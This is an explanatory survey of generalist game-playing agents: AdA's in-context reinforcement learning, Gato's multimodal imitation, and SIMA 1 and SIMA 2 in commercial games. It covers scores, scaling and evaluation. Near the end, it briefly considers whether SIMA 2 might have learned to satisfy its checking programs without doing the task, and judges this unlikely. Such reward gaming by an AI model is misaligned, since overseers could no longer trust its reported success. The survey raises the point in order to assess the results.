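AdA improved on more than 80% of the tasks. It earned some reward on 88% of them in the first trial, but its score at the 20th percentile shows that the reward was often very small. Most of the gain on those harder tasks came from experience during the test. AdA also made use of more trials than it had in training, where episodes had at most six.

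Learning to adapt did not make AdA's first attempts worse. A control agent trained the same way, but with only one trial per episode, got the same first-trial scores. AdA's first-trial score was also the same whether the episode had one trial or eight, although it receives the number of trials as an input. An ideal learner might sometimes give up reward in the first of eight trials to gather information. The team suggests that doing so may not increase total reward in XLand 2.0, or that training discouraged it by rewarding every trial and discounting later reward. With γ at 0.99, a reward one 20-second trial later counts for about 22% of an immediate one, and a reward one 40-second trial later counts for about 5%.

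A separate agent trained on a mixture of single-player and cooperative two-player tasks improved on almost 90% of the two-player test tasks. In Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, an opaque wall separates the players, who must pass three objects over it in a particular order. Two copies of the agent did this more successfully with more trials. On 216 tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies scored much higher than one copy paired with a partner that acted at random. The team attributes the gap to a division of labour, but some of it could instead come from the random partner getting in the way. A comparison with a partner that stood still would have helped to rule this out.

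### The comparison with human players

The claim that AdA adapts on a "human timescale" is based on 30 single-player probe tasks. The team recruited 100 people, who first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and mechanics of XLand. Because people remember tasks they have already played, each person played each probe task in only one episode, of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. Each combination of task and number of trials had an average of 19.3 human results.

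Both AdA and the human players got higher median scores with more trials, and AdA improved at least as steeply as the players, especially over the first few trials. The players used the simulator over a network connection, and some reported lag, which may have lowered their scores in tasks that need precise movement. To allow for such differences, the team rescaled each group's scores from its own minimum to its own maximum. AdA's curve then lay above the human one. Rescaling removes any difference in skill, so this result shows only that AdA approached its own best level at least as quickly as people approached theirs, and a player can reach a lower best level sooner.

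AdA never trained on the probe tasks, but the Adaptive Agents Team used scores on them to choose the training settings of its best agent, so the probe tasks are not an entirely independent test. The 1,000 generated tasks are a better guide to AdA's performance, although they have no human scores.

The "human timescale" refers only to the minutes of the test. Before it, AdA had centuries of practice in this one kind of world, while the people had 23 practice tasks and their experience of ordinary life. AdA and the people also differed in which tasks they could solve. AdA solved Small Workstation, All Rules Visible, in which a player on a high plateau has to combine eight objects without knocking any over the edge. People failed at it, probably because it requires precise control, but they solved Spacer Tool, which AdA could not.

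### Scaling

The team varied the size of the network, the length of its memory and the supply of training tasks:

| What changed | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer parameters | 6 million to 265 million | Larger networks scored higher, with the largest gains after several trials |
| Effective memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memories scored higher, even in episodes of at most 1,500 steps |
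| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, and the bigger of two networks gained more from it |
| Variety of worlds | An empty room or 4,000 layouts | Networks above 42 million parameters got worse in the empty room but kept improving with varied layouts |

The smaller task pool combines 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger one combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The team concludes that large networks tend to overfit a small pool, meaning they learn its particular tasks too closely. The empty-room experiment also supports this conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because the agents in the two conditions learned from different teachers.

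The benefit of a larger network depends on whether networks are compared at equal numbers of training steps, as in the table, or at equal computation. When the team gave every network the same total computation, performance peaked at about 57 million Transformer parameters. The largest network could train for only about 5 billion steps, against 97 billion for the smallest, so it had barely finished its distillation phase. Inefficient code for running large networks one step at a time may have been part of the problem. When the team counted only the computation for updating the weights, larger networks still did better. Longer memory helped even at equal total computation.

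Most of these experiments used a single run per setting. The team justified this by running one smaller version of AdA five times; its median scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.04. The large effects are unlikely to be noise, but the evidence doesn't establish a precise scaling law.

### Longer episodes and demonstrations

AdA stopped improving after about 13 trials. To find out why, the team separately varied the number of trials per training episode and the length of the memory. Raising the maximum number of trials from 6 to 24 helped most. Extending the effective memory from 1,800 to 7,200 steps, by having a small recurrent network summarise the steps and storing only some of them, helped further. The longer memory was no use without longer training episodes, because shorter ones never required it. With both changes, AdA kept adapting for more than 30 minutes, so the limit came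 from the training setup and not from in-context learning in general.

The team also tested whether AdA could learn from a demonstration. A fine-tuned copy of AdA controlled the avatar for the first trial while AdA received the usual observations, and then AdA took over. AdA hadn't been trained on demonstrations, yet in the median task it did better than AdA without one, whatever the number of trials. It didn't copy the demonstration perfectly, and its score dropped when it took control.

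Demonstrations helped most with short routes and with solutions that involved one or two production rules. When a solution needed three or more, AdA usually remembered only some of them and went back to exploring. Long navigation tasks didn't benefit either, probably because the demonstration was too long for AdA's memory.

A demonstration could also correct a mistake that AdA kept repeating. In one probe task, a yellow cube is visible at the start but drops out of sight before the path divides, and the player has to go right. Recordings on the website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* show AdA taking the left path for several trials without any reward. After one demonstration by a person, it reliably went right. AdA had not tried the other path unaided, even with only two to choose from, so its exploration could be much less systematic than it looks in Wrong Pair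 Disappears.

### Where adaptation stopped

In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects close together, but lifting either one or touching it with the body destroys it. The solution is to push them together with a third object. AdA failed this task, even after a person demonstrated the solution, and so did the copy fine-tuned on the probe tasks. AdA also failed with a demonstration of Transform to Transport, in which the player must turn a fragile object into one that is safe to carry, move it, and turn it back.

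The team attributes the failure to these tasks being too far from the training distribution, since tasks that require one object to move another are extremely rare in XLand. AdA also failed after a demonstration, which supports this explanation because it had been shown what to do, so missing information was not the only problem. It may have lacked the motor skill to push with a held object or the ability to recognise such pushing when it saw it, and the experiments don't show which. In either case, memory let AdA choose and combine behaviours it had learned in training, but one example was not enough to add a new one.

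AdA is strong evidence that an agent can learn within a context without language pretraining. It improved over successive attempts in a 3D world that it saw only as images, and it had not been trained on any text. Large language models can also pick up a task from a few examples in their input, but they have been trained on a great deal of text. AdA's ability must come from RL on a very large range of tasks, with a suitable memory and a curriculum.

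The same results are only weak evidence of how AdA would handle unfamiliar kinds of problem. XLand 2.0 has four shapes in three colours, so there are 12 kinds of object and only 78 possible pairs. The hidden rules in a test are new, but they have the same form as those in training. AdA had already learned in training that objects combine, that some combinations are dead ends, and that the world resets after each trial. It also receives an exact reward at every step of the test, which Abi Raad and colleagues could not get from commercial games. The team didn't compare AdA with a version that started from a pretrained language model, so its results don't show whether general knowledge about tools would have helped with Spacer Tool.

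### Later work on in-context reinforcement learning

Later researchers have reduced the computation needed to study the problem, changed how the agent infers its task, and combined meta-RL with language models. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) rebuilds XLand's system of rules and goals as an open-source grid world, with benchmarks of millions of unique tasks. The environment can run at millions of steps per second on a graphics processor. It has no first-person images or complicated physics, so researchers can study the discovery of hidden rules separately from vision and motor control, which AdA had to learn at the same time.

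AdA uses one network both to work out what the task is and to decide how to act. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, 2025) separates the two. Its system, CRAFT, infers a representation of the task from the sequence of states and rewards, without using the agent's actions, and passes it to a policy. Leaving out the actions is meant to stop the inference from depending on one particular policy. On ML-10, a robot-arm benchmark, CRAFT adapted faster and generalised better than the meta-RL systems in the comparison. This supports the idea that an agent can infer a new task from experience, though ML-10 is much narrower than XLand. Soufi Enavati still describes poor generalisation to unseen tasks as a common problem for standard RL.

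Other researchers use *algorithm distillation*, in which a sequence model learns from recordings of another RL algorithm's training and then reproduces the improvement in context. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* applies this approach with Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer. It states that performance may vary with the sequence model and the context length a task requires, and that meta-RL usually assumes its tasks have some basic similarities. Both general points match AdA's results. XLand 2.0 guarantees similarities between its tasks because one program generates them all.

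*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a test that uses more varied tasks and starts from a pretrained model. Its method, ORBIT, trains a large language model with RL over several consecutive episodes of the same task, much as AdA trained over several trials. The training games include Minesweeper and Blackjack, and the test games include Mastermind and Maze. The games differ in dynamics, observations and best strategies, so a policy for one would be of little use in another.

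In this respect the ORBIT test is more demanding than AdA's, which drew new rules from a familiar generator. But it isolates the effect of meta-RL less well, because the language model has probably read about games such as Mastermind, as Gemini had about Minecraft. To measure what meta-RL adds, researchers have to compare the trained model with the same language model before that training. Even a large gain would not show what meta-RL can do without pretrained knowledge, as AdA does.

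## Gato and SIMA 1: imitation across many tasks

Unlike the XLand agent and AdA, Gato and SIMA 1 learned by imitation. Imitation makes it practical to train one network on hundreds of tasks, including tasks without a programmed reward, but it leaves open whether the network can do better than the demonstrations it learned from.

### How Gato turns everything into one sequence

A language model works on *tokens*, numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. Reed and colleagues converted everything that Gato receives or produces into a similar sequence, so that one Transformer could process all of it:

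| Data | Conversion | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Split into pieces from a fixed vocabulary | 0 to 31,999 |
| Button presses and other discrete values | Used as whole numbers | 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint angles, torques and other continuous values | Rescaled to between −1 and 1, then sorted into 1,024 bins of equal width | 32,000 to 33,023 |
| Images | Cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order | None; a small image network turns each square into a list of numbers |

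Button presses share their numbers with text, so the network has to tell them apart from context.

For continuous observations, such as the angle x of a joint, the rescaling is

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100|x| + 1) / log(25,601).

An angle of 0.5 becomes 0.387, which falls in bin 710 and gives token 32,710. The logarithm gives small values a finer scale. Moving from 0 to 0.01 crosses about 35 bins, while moving from 0.50 to 0.51 crosses only one. Actions already lie between −1 and 1, so Gato bins them without applying this formula.

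Each time step contributes its observation tokens, then a separator, then its action tokens. The next step follows in the same order. Gato trains on these sequences much as a language model trains on text, with the loss

L = −Σ m(l) · log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁),

where sₗ is the token at position l. The mask m(l) is 1 for text and recorded actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learns to continue a sentence or choose an action, but not to predict the next image. For game and robot data, this is the behavioural cloning loss from the start of the report, with one difference: an action may consist of several tokens, which Gato produces one after another. Software then converts them back into a button press or a set of torques and applies the result to the environment.

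Gato has 1.18 billion parameters. Reed and colleagues kept it this small so that it could control a real robot in real time. Training took about four days and covered roughly 520 billion tokens, counting repeats. The control recordings alone contain about 1.5 trillion tokens, so most of the dataset can't have been used in training.

### Where the demonstrations came from

Gato mostly imitated RL agents, each trained for a particular environment. For each Atari game, for instance, the researchers trained an agent with Muesli, the algorithm that AdA later used, and kept about 20,000 episodes from its training. They then filtered the data across environments, keeping only episodes whose total reward was at least 80% of the best the agent could sustain.

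A few of the teachers were of other kinds. BabyAI is a grid world in which the player follows instructions in a simple synthetic language. Its recordings came from a scripted bot that can use information hidden from an ordinary player to work out the best solution. For four tasks with a simulated robot arm, the specialist had learned from human demonstrations.

Many of Gato's 604 tasks are also similar to one another. DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D levels, supplies 254 of them, mostly hand-built levels with almost the same map. Another 110 come from versions of the DeepMind Control Suite, in which the agent moves or balances simulated bodies, and 38 more involve walking or hopping bodies with different limbs removed. The published list of training data contains 596 control tasks, so the total of 604 appears to include eight text and image datasets.

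### Choosing a task with a demonstration

Two tasks may involve the same robot arm, kinds of observation and actions, and differ only in what the arm should do. Gato has no input that names the task, so the researchers place part of a successful demonstration at the start of the sequence, and the network continues in the same way. They trained Gato for this by adding such a prompt to a quarter of the training sequences. Half of the prompts came from the end of an episode, where the finished result is often visible, and the other half from anywhere in the episode.

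The prompt also helps prevent what Reed and colleagues call "self-delusion", a weakness of this kind of model. Gato's past actions remain in its input as evidence about which task it is doing. If its first few actions happen to suit the wrong task, they make that task look more likely, and Gato may carry on with it. A demonstration at the start makes the task less ambiguous before Gato acts.

In practice, Gato's prompt selects a task it already knows and doesn't teach it a new one. Gato's context holds 1,024 tokens, and one camera image can take up more than a hundred of them, so the context may fit only a few time steps of a demonstration. In early tests on new environments, Gato did not do significantly better with a demonstration than without one. AdA could use a demonstration of a task it had never seen, but it had a much longer memory and its training rewarded it for using that memory.

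Only a small part of Gato's control data includes written instructions that specify the task. BabyAI's 46 levels and some DeepMind Lab levels have them, but Atari games and Control Suite tasks do not. Gato's success on most control tasks is therefore not evidence that it understands English descriptions of them, even though the same network also trained on web pages and books.

### Scores on the training tasks

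The researchers ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task and placed its average score on a scale from random play to the specialist:

(Gato's score − random score) / (specialist's score − random score).

If random play earns 10 points, the specialist 110 and Gato 60, Gato's score is 50%. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, or about three quarters.

| Group of tasks | Gato's result |
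|---|---|
| Atari, 51 games | At least the average human score in 23 games, and over twice that score in 11 |
| BabyAI, 46 levels | Over 80% of the bot's score on all but three levels |
| Meta-World, 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm | Over 50% on 44 tasks, over 80% on 35 and over 90% on 3 |
| DeepMind Control Suite, 30 tasks without images | Over 50% on 21 tasks and over 80% on 18 |

Gato scored 75% on BossLevel, the hardest BabyAI level. Two earlier systems scored 77% and 90% after training on that level alone, with a million demonstrations each. Gato came within two points of the first, though it had only 100,000 episodes per level and was also learning hundreds of other tasks.

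A score of 100% represents different levels of skill in different environments. In BabyAI, it means matching a bot that plays optimally. In DeepMind Lab, it means matching an agent that was trained on 18 levels and then recorded on 237 others without further training. That may be much easier than matching a true expert. DeepMind Lab makes up over 40% of the tasks, so the headline figure depends heavily on how good this one agent was.

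Gato's language skills were weaker. It could describe a photograph or hold a short conversation, but Reed and colleagues acknowledge that its replies were often superficial or factually wrong.

### Stacking blocks with a real robot

In the most demanding test, Gato controlled a real robot arm and had 20 seconds to put a red plastic block on a blue one, ignoring a green one. The block shapes varied, and Gato made 200 attempts with each of five sets of shapes that were absent from its training data.

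Gato stacked objects about as well as a network trained by imitation on stacking alone. On three of the five object sets, it succeeded in 24.5%, 50.5% and 66.5% of attempts, against 23%, 39.3% and 66% for the single-task network. One network could therefore learn a physical skill alongside hundreds of simulated ones without falling behind a specialised imitator, though both networks were still far from stacking reliably.

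The robot needed a command every 0.05 seconds, and Gato took about 0.01 seconds too long for each one, even after the researchers shortened its context to a length of 1. That length apparently means a single time step, which would leave no room for a demonstration. A demonstration was hardly necessary, because every robot recording in the training data showed the same goal of stacking red on blue.

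The researchers had to train Gato further to stack the blue block on the green one, even though only two colours in the goal had changed. A person spent 2 hours and 45 minutes guiding the arm through 500 demonstrations, and the researchers added some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. It usually moved towards the blue block but almost never completed a stable stack. Gato's earlier training clearly made the new task quicker to learn.

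### The dispute over scaling Gato

Gato appeared in May 2022 and set off a public argument about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI as resourceful and wide-ranging as a person. Tristan Greene, a journalist at The Next Web, argued that Gato was a bundle of narrow models, like a console that stores 600 games rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. He thought a general intelligence would be able to learn new things without prior training.

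Nando de Freitas, who oversaw the Gato project, replied on Twitter on 14 May: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Besides size, his list of remaining problems included safety, efficiency, faster sampling, "smarter memory", more kinds of data and better data. He wrote that solving these problems would deliver AGI, and that philosophy about symbols would not help.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, called this position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", though he granted that the name was not entirely fair. He argued that larger networks still made the kinds of error that critics had described in 1988, especially when they had to combine familiar concepts. For example, the image generator DALL-E 2 failed to draw "a red cube on top of a blue cube". He added that a strategy that solves some problems will not necessarily solve the rest. He also quoted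 Murray Shanahan, a researcher at DeepMind, who saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation. Marcus wrote in a later newsletter that De Freitas never answered these objections.

The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined the debate on 17 May. In posts reproduced in *Human Level AI* (2022), he called scaling "necessary but not sufficient" because some fundamental concepts were still missing. He thought a few might be close, but said nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive because nobody knew how many were needed. Jacob Andreas of MIT made an objection closer to Greene's. According to VentureBeat's summary, he argued that doing many things is different from adapting to tasks unlike those in training.

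Gato's results support parts of both positions. Reed and colleagues trained versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger ones scored higher after the same amount of data. This supports de Freitas's expectation that a bigger Gato would perform its tasks better. But the comparison covers only tasks from the training set, and Andreas and Greene were asking about new ones. On new tasks, the evidence favoured the critics, since demonstrations in the prompt hardly helped and Gato needed 500 recordings to adapt to a change of block colours.

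Gato uses the same weights for all tasks, so Greene is wrong to describe the network as a bundle of models. A milder criticism is more defensible, namely that Gato's results did not yet show the full benefit of sharing one model. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a survey of research on agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, makes this point.

De Freitas and LeCun disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Both thought that scale helps and that something else is needed. De Freitas described what else was needed as scaling challenges, such as longer memory, while LeCun expected new concepts. A test of Gato couldn't settle this, partly because they might classify the same future invention differently.

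According to *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025), the computation needed to train general policies from scratch was a bottleneck, and researchers after Gato began to build pretrained models of text and images into their agents. SIMA 1, which used pretrained vision, was an intermediate step in this shift.

### SIMA 1's interface and games

Gato's inputs and outputs changed from one environment to the next, but SIMA 1 uses the same interface everywhere. It receives screen images and an English instruction, and returns keyboard and mouse actions. It has no access to a game's internal state. Abi Raad and colleagues chose this interface because people use it too, so a network can copy human actions directly and operate a new game without a custom connection.

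Commercial games don't pause while the agent computes its next action, and sending images and actions over a network adds more delay. To compensate, the researchers trained SIMA 1 to predict the actions that come slightly after the image it receives, eight at a time.

The games differ widely in appearance and rules. In Goat Simulator 3, the player is a goat that can headbutt, lick and drive in a world with exaggerated physics. Satisfactory players build factories on an alien planet, and Teardown players plan robberies in buildings they can demolish. In Valheim, players hunt, craft and sail in a world based on Norse mythology, while in No Man's Sky they fly between planets, gather resources and maintain a spaceship. The four research environments are simpler and easier to control. They include Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent can cook or paint, and Construction Lab, where it builds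 with interlocking blocks.

Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), the public announcement, reports nine commercial games, compared with seven in the technical paper. The researchers did not train the paper's main agent on Hydroneer or Wobbly Life, which they reserved for informal tests of unfamiliar games.

### Two ways of collecting instructions

Ordinary recordings of play contain actions but no instructions. The researchers paired the two in two ways.

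In a *setter-solver* session, two people share one view of the game, and the solver carries out the setter's instructions. Each instruction comes before the behaviour, as it does when a user instructs the agent. The setter can also ask for things that a player wouldn't choose to do alone.

In the other method, people first play freely, then watch the recording and write instructions that would have led to what they did. The play is natural, and the instructions describe what happened. However, the recording may not show why the player did it. Someone who chopped down a tree may have been gathering wood, clearing a path or trying out an axe. Players also mostly do what they like, so instructions for other activities are likely to be rare.

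The researchers removed poor recordings and gave more weight to the most useful data. They focused on instructions that a player can carry out within about 10 seconds, such as "climb the ladder" or "open the map". For a longer project, such as building a camp, the user has to give a series of short instructions.

### From screen to keypress

SIMA 1 processes each image with its two pretrained vision models, SPARC and Phenaki. It uses Phenaki, the video model, only for its internal description of the scene, not to generate possible next frames. Transformers trained from scratch combine the output of both models with the encoded instruction and a memory of earlier steps. A final network turns the result into keyboard and mouse actions. During training, the agent learned both to imitate actions and to predict whether it had completed the goal.

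Imitation creates a particular problem for following instructions. Many actions are likely whatever the user asks for, because players do them all the time. If gathering resources is common in the recordings, the agent may start to gather them when the user has asked for something else. SIMA 1 counters this with *classifier-free guidance*, a method first developed for image generators. The agent calculates its preferences for each action twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

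adjusted score = score with instruction + λ · (score with instruction − score without instruction).

The scores are *logits*, numbers that a standard formula converts into probabilities. The strength λ is set by the researchers. Suppose the user asks the agent to go to its ship while it stands beside a mineral deposit, and only two actions are possible. With λ = 1 and invented scores, the calculation is:

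| Action | With the instruction | Without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Walk to the ship | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The adjustment raises the probability that the agent walks from 38% to 73%. The instruction had already made walking more likely, and guidance amplifies that effect without further training. Guidance can't help when the agent doesn't understand the instruction, because the two sets of scores would then differ little or in the wrong direction. SIMA 1 performed noticeably better with guidance than without it in the research environments where Abi Raad and colleagues compared the two.

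### Measuring success without a score

SIMA 1's imitation loss, which falls as the agent assigns higher probability to the recorded actions, was at most weakly related to its performance beyond the most basic skills. A network can predict most of a player's keypresses correctly and still miss the few that determine whether the task succeeds, so the researchers had to evaluate SIMA 1 by letting it play. Reed and colleagues had met a similar problem with Gato and decided not to report its loss on held-out data.

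They judged its play in three ways:

| Method | Where it works | How it decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Three research environments | A program checks the true state of the simulated world | Commercial games don't provide this information |
| Text recognition | Mainly No Man's Sky and Valheim | Software reads messages on the screen, such as a notice that the player has collected a resource | It covers only events that the game announces |
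| Human judges | Any game | Experienced players watch recordings, usually five per video | It is slow and expensive |

The tests are designed to stop agents from passing by accident. In the research environments, many tasks include distracting objects, and the agent fails at once if it touches one. Human judges also had to mark an attempt as a failure if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

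If a task starts with only a carrot, a knife and a cutting board in the scene, an agent might cut the carrot without using the instruction. The researchers therefore looked for starting situations that allow several reasonable actions and, ideally, tested more than one instruction from each. The full set contains 1,485 tasks in seven environments, ranging from "turn left" to comparing the cost of two items in a crafting menu.

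### Results by environment and skill

SIMA 1 completed tasks in all seven environments but was far from reliable in any. It did best in Playhouse and WorldLab, two of the simpler research environments, and less well in the commercial games. Construction Lab, a research environment where tasks depend on placing and connecting blocks in three dimensions, was also difficult. This suggests that visual complexity is not the only obstacle.

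The results by skill are consistent with this. Combat, building and tool use, which all require precise actions or good spatial understanding, were among the hardest categories. The category names can be misleading, though, because instructions to "look" at something include "look at a planet", for which the agent may have to steer a spaceship.

The averages come from three training runs, which reduces the effect of one lucky run. In the commercial games, however, each run had only one attempt per task, so the results are better evidence about groups of tasks than about any single instruction. SIMA 1 did better on average than agents trained on one environment each, and it performed some basic skills in games it hadn't trained on.

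The researchers compared SIMA 1 with people on a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky. The human players were experienced in the game and had taken part in the data collection. The same judges assessed the agent and the players, and didn't know that some recordings showed people.

| Player | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human players | 60% |
| SIMA 1 | 34% |
| An imitation agent that trained and played without instructions | 11% |

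The success rate of the agent without instructions measures how often ordinary play satisfies the judges by chance. SIMA 1 scored 23 percentage points above that baseline, a little under half of the human players' 49-point lead over it.

The human score reflects the judging as much as the difficulty of the game. Some players opened an unrelated menu before recharging a tool, or switched to another mode when told to mine oxygen, and the strict rules counted these attempts as failures. Judges also disagreed about ambiguous instructions, so even a perfect player might not reach 100%. An agent that imitates such players is likely to copy their detours along with their skills, and the judges would penalise it for these as well as for its own errors.

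*SIMA 2* later reported further limits of SIMA 1. The agent could follow only short, direct instructions, couldn't reply to the user or reason about its actions, and was often brittle in new situations.

### Beating the demonstrator and learning from failure

The imitation loss rewards a network for matching the recorded action, so choosing a better action that was not recorded increases the loss. Scores on Gato's scale measure how closely the network approached its teachers, not whether it could have found a better method.

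An imitator can still outperform its teacher's average. If the teacher succeeds in half of its attempts and the researchers keep only the successes, the network learns from better examples than the teacher's usual play. Something like this may have happened when Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato on demonstrations of the five held-out sets of blocks. With 10 episodes, Gato matched the agent that had produced the demonstrations, and with 100 or 1,000 it did better. The network also received information about how well each recorded episode had gone, so reward again played a part in the data. Gato could have improved on the teacher's results by repeating the teacher's better attempts more consistently, without discovering anything new.

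Atari performance similarly depended on the recordings. A network of Gato's size trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44 of 51 games. In the other seven, the RL agents that made the recordings also scored below the human average.

SIMA 1 performed well below the human players it was compared with in No Man's Sky. More data or a larger network might narrow that gap, and one comparison isn't enough to tell whether imitation would level off at human performance or below it.

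Neither agent changed its weights in response to its own attempts. This matters because recordings of competent players contain few examples of how to recover from a bad mistake, and filtering Gato's data removed many of the worst episodes. After an unusual error, an imitator is in a situation its training barely covered, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes this weakness in a more recent agent built from a pretrained model of text and images. After supervised training on demonstrations, the agent is capable but "rarely exhibits robustness to mistakes", which the paper attributes to a lack of varied data.

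An agent needs a signal that it has failed in order to learn from its failures. SIMA 1's games provided one only for events they announced on screen. For everything else, Abi Raad and colleagues relied on people watching videos, which is far too slow for the millions of attempts that RL often requires.

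## SIMA 2: a Gemini model trained to act

SIMA 1 couldn't reply to its user, was limited to the words in its gameplay annotations and couldn't learn from its own failures. The SIMA Team addressed all three limits by training Gemini Flash-Lite, a fast but less capable Gemini model, first with supervised finetuning and then with reinforcement learning. *SIMA 2* reports that Gemini models without this training almost always failed the game tasks. The team relates this to *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that playing chess or summarizing legal documents has proved easier to automate than clearing a dinner table.

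### Key presses as text

SIMA 2 receives current and recent images of the game screen, a prompt containing the user's instruction, earlier instructions, and its own earlier reasoning and replies. Like SIMA 1, it has no access to the game's internal state. At each step it can produce internal reasoning, dialogue with the user, actions, or a combination of these.

The actions cover 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks and movements. Gato used a reserved range of token numbers for continuous actions, but SIMA 2 writes its actions as text in a fixed format. An ordinary program then converts the text into key presses and mouse movements, several steps at a time.

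The team could fine-tune Gemini on actions in this form as it would on any other text. The standard SFT loss is of the same kind as Gato's, so words of reasoning, words of dialogue and key names all contribute to it in the same way.

### Human play and general data

Recordings of human play make up most of the training data. The team recorded setter-solver sessions and free play that was annotated later, as Abi Raad and colleagues had done for SIMA 1. It also recorded *game-tasks*, in which a player starts from a saved position with an instruction such as "Craft a stone axe" and plays until the task is done or time runs out. The team cut most of the recordings into short *spans*, each with a single instruction, and used Gemini models to write additional labels.

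Fine-tuning on key presses alone could damage the abilities that made Gemini a useful starting point, because networks often lose old skills when they train on a new kind of data, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. The team therefore mixed the gameplay with general data of the kind used to pretrain Gemini. They call the mixture "crucial" for preserving vision, dialogue and reasoning, but give no scores for a version trained without the general data.

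### Bridge examples

Recordings of human play show what players did but don't include their thoughts or any conversation with a user. A model trained on such recordings and on general text might learn to play and to talk without learning to connect the two. To teach this connection, the team created *bridge data*. They selected a relatively small number of high-quality recordings in which the player completed the task, then used Gemini Pro, a more capable model, to add reasoning and dialogue.

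Suppose a player has to fetch water, looks around and walks to a river on the left. Gemini Pro might insert "There is a river on the left, so I'll go there" just before the player turns. The reasoning has to fit what the player could see at the time, so it can't mention the river before the river comes into view. Other examples show a player correcting a mistake, following several instructions in a row or using something seen earlier. Some include steps with no action after the task is complete, which teach the agent to stand still when it has finished.

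The added reasoning, like instructions written after free play, may not match the player's real reasons. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the agent to write such reasoning before it acts. This text becomes part of the agent's input, so it can affect the agent's actions, but training on plausible explanations doesn't ensure that it does.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

After SFT, SIMA 2 practised in its training worlds and learned from the results. Each RL task has three parts,

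x = (s₀, g, v),

where s₀ is a saved position in a game, g is an instruction, and v is a program that checks the outcome. If v returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, RL adjusts the weights to increase the expected value of v. For "gather wood", for example, v might look for the game's message that the player has collected some. Some tasks also give extra rewards for following instructions closely and being easy to control.

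People supplied most of the tasks. They started at random positions, explored, and suggested several things a player could do from there. The team generated more tasks by running the checking programs on recordings of human play. If a program detects that a player collected wood 12 minutes into a recording, the team can start a new wood-gathering task from a position saved shortly before. The team removed tasks that people couldn't complete within the time limit. In other tasks, the agent sees a screenshot with a question about it and gets a reward for answering correctly.

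Unlike the XLand agent, SIMA 2 could already play when RL began, so it was much more likely to earn a first reward. But its rewards cover fewer goals because the checking programs can't judge every instruction. Practice on the tasks they can check can help with other requests only if the skills carry over.

The team has not published the size of the model, the proportions of the data mixture, the number of RL tasks or the RL algorithm, so researchers outside Google can't reproduce the training or tell how much practice the results required.

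### From an instruction to key presses

One of the team's examples shows how the parts work together. The agent stands in a street, and the user writes, "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato."

1. SIMA 2 receives the current frame, with several houses in view, and the instruction.
2. It writes internal reasoning that connects "ripe tomato" with the red house down the street on the right.
3. It replies to the user.
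4. It writes a group of actions. The published example doesn't list the keys, but in many games this would mean moving the mouse right to turn and holding W to walk.
5. The conversion program carries out the actions, and SIMA 2 receives a new frame. Its earlier reasoning is still in its input, so it can continue towards the red house without interpreting the description again.
6. It reaches the house, where it should stop.

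Gemini had already learned to associate tomatoes with red during pretraining. Human recordings taught the agent how to walk and turn in a game, and bridge examples taught it to state a conclusion such as "the red house" before acting. RL could then reinforce actions that led to the right place. SIMA 1 could have learned to go to a red house from similar recordings, but it could not have used the word "tomato" unless it appeared in its annotations.

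### A harder set of tests

The team measured success with programs and human judges, as it had for SIMA 1, but added many more tasks. For some tasks, the message that signals success now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, so an agent that opens the right menu by accident and immediately closes it would fail. Other tasks allow only a limited number of actions after completion, so the agent has to recognise that it has finished.

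More of the tests also consist of several instructions in sequence, and the agent must complete every one. If the steps were independent, an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete a sequence of three only about 73% of the time.

SIMA 1 scores lower on these tests than on the original ones, so its new results can't be compared with those from 2024. The new tests may also give SIMA 2 an advantage, because some of them now require the agent to stand still after finishing a task, which SIMA 2 learned to do from its bridge examples.

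The choice of worlds may also put SIMA 1 at a disadvantage. The comparison averages over the ten worlds in which SIMA 2 trained. The main SIMA 1 agent of 2024 hadn't trained on Hydroneer or Wobbly Life, and the team added Space Engineers, a game about mining and building in space, only after SIMA 1. Three of the ten worlds were therefore new to SIMA 1 unless the team retrained it for the comparison, which *SIMA 2* doesn't mention.

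### Results in the training games

The overall success rates of both agents and of human players appear in SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act inside virtual worlds* (2025):

| Player | Task completion rate |
|---|---|
| SIMA 1 | 31% |
| SIMA 2 | 65% |
| Human players | 71% |

On these figures, SIMA 2 closed 34 percentage points of the 40-point gap between SIMA 1 and the human players. These players had experience with the games because they had helped collect the training data for them.

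The improvement was similar whether programs or people judged success. SIMA 2's RL training had used checking programs, so it could have learned to satisfy a program without doing the task, but the similar results from human judges make that unlikely to be the main explanation. SIMA 2 also improved on SIMA 1 in nearly every world, and by a large margin in the commercial games, which have more complicated menus and scenery than the research environments.

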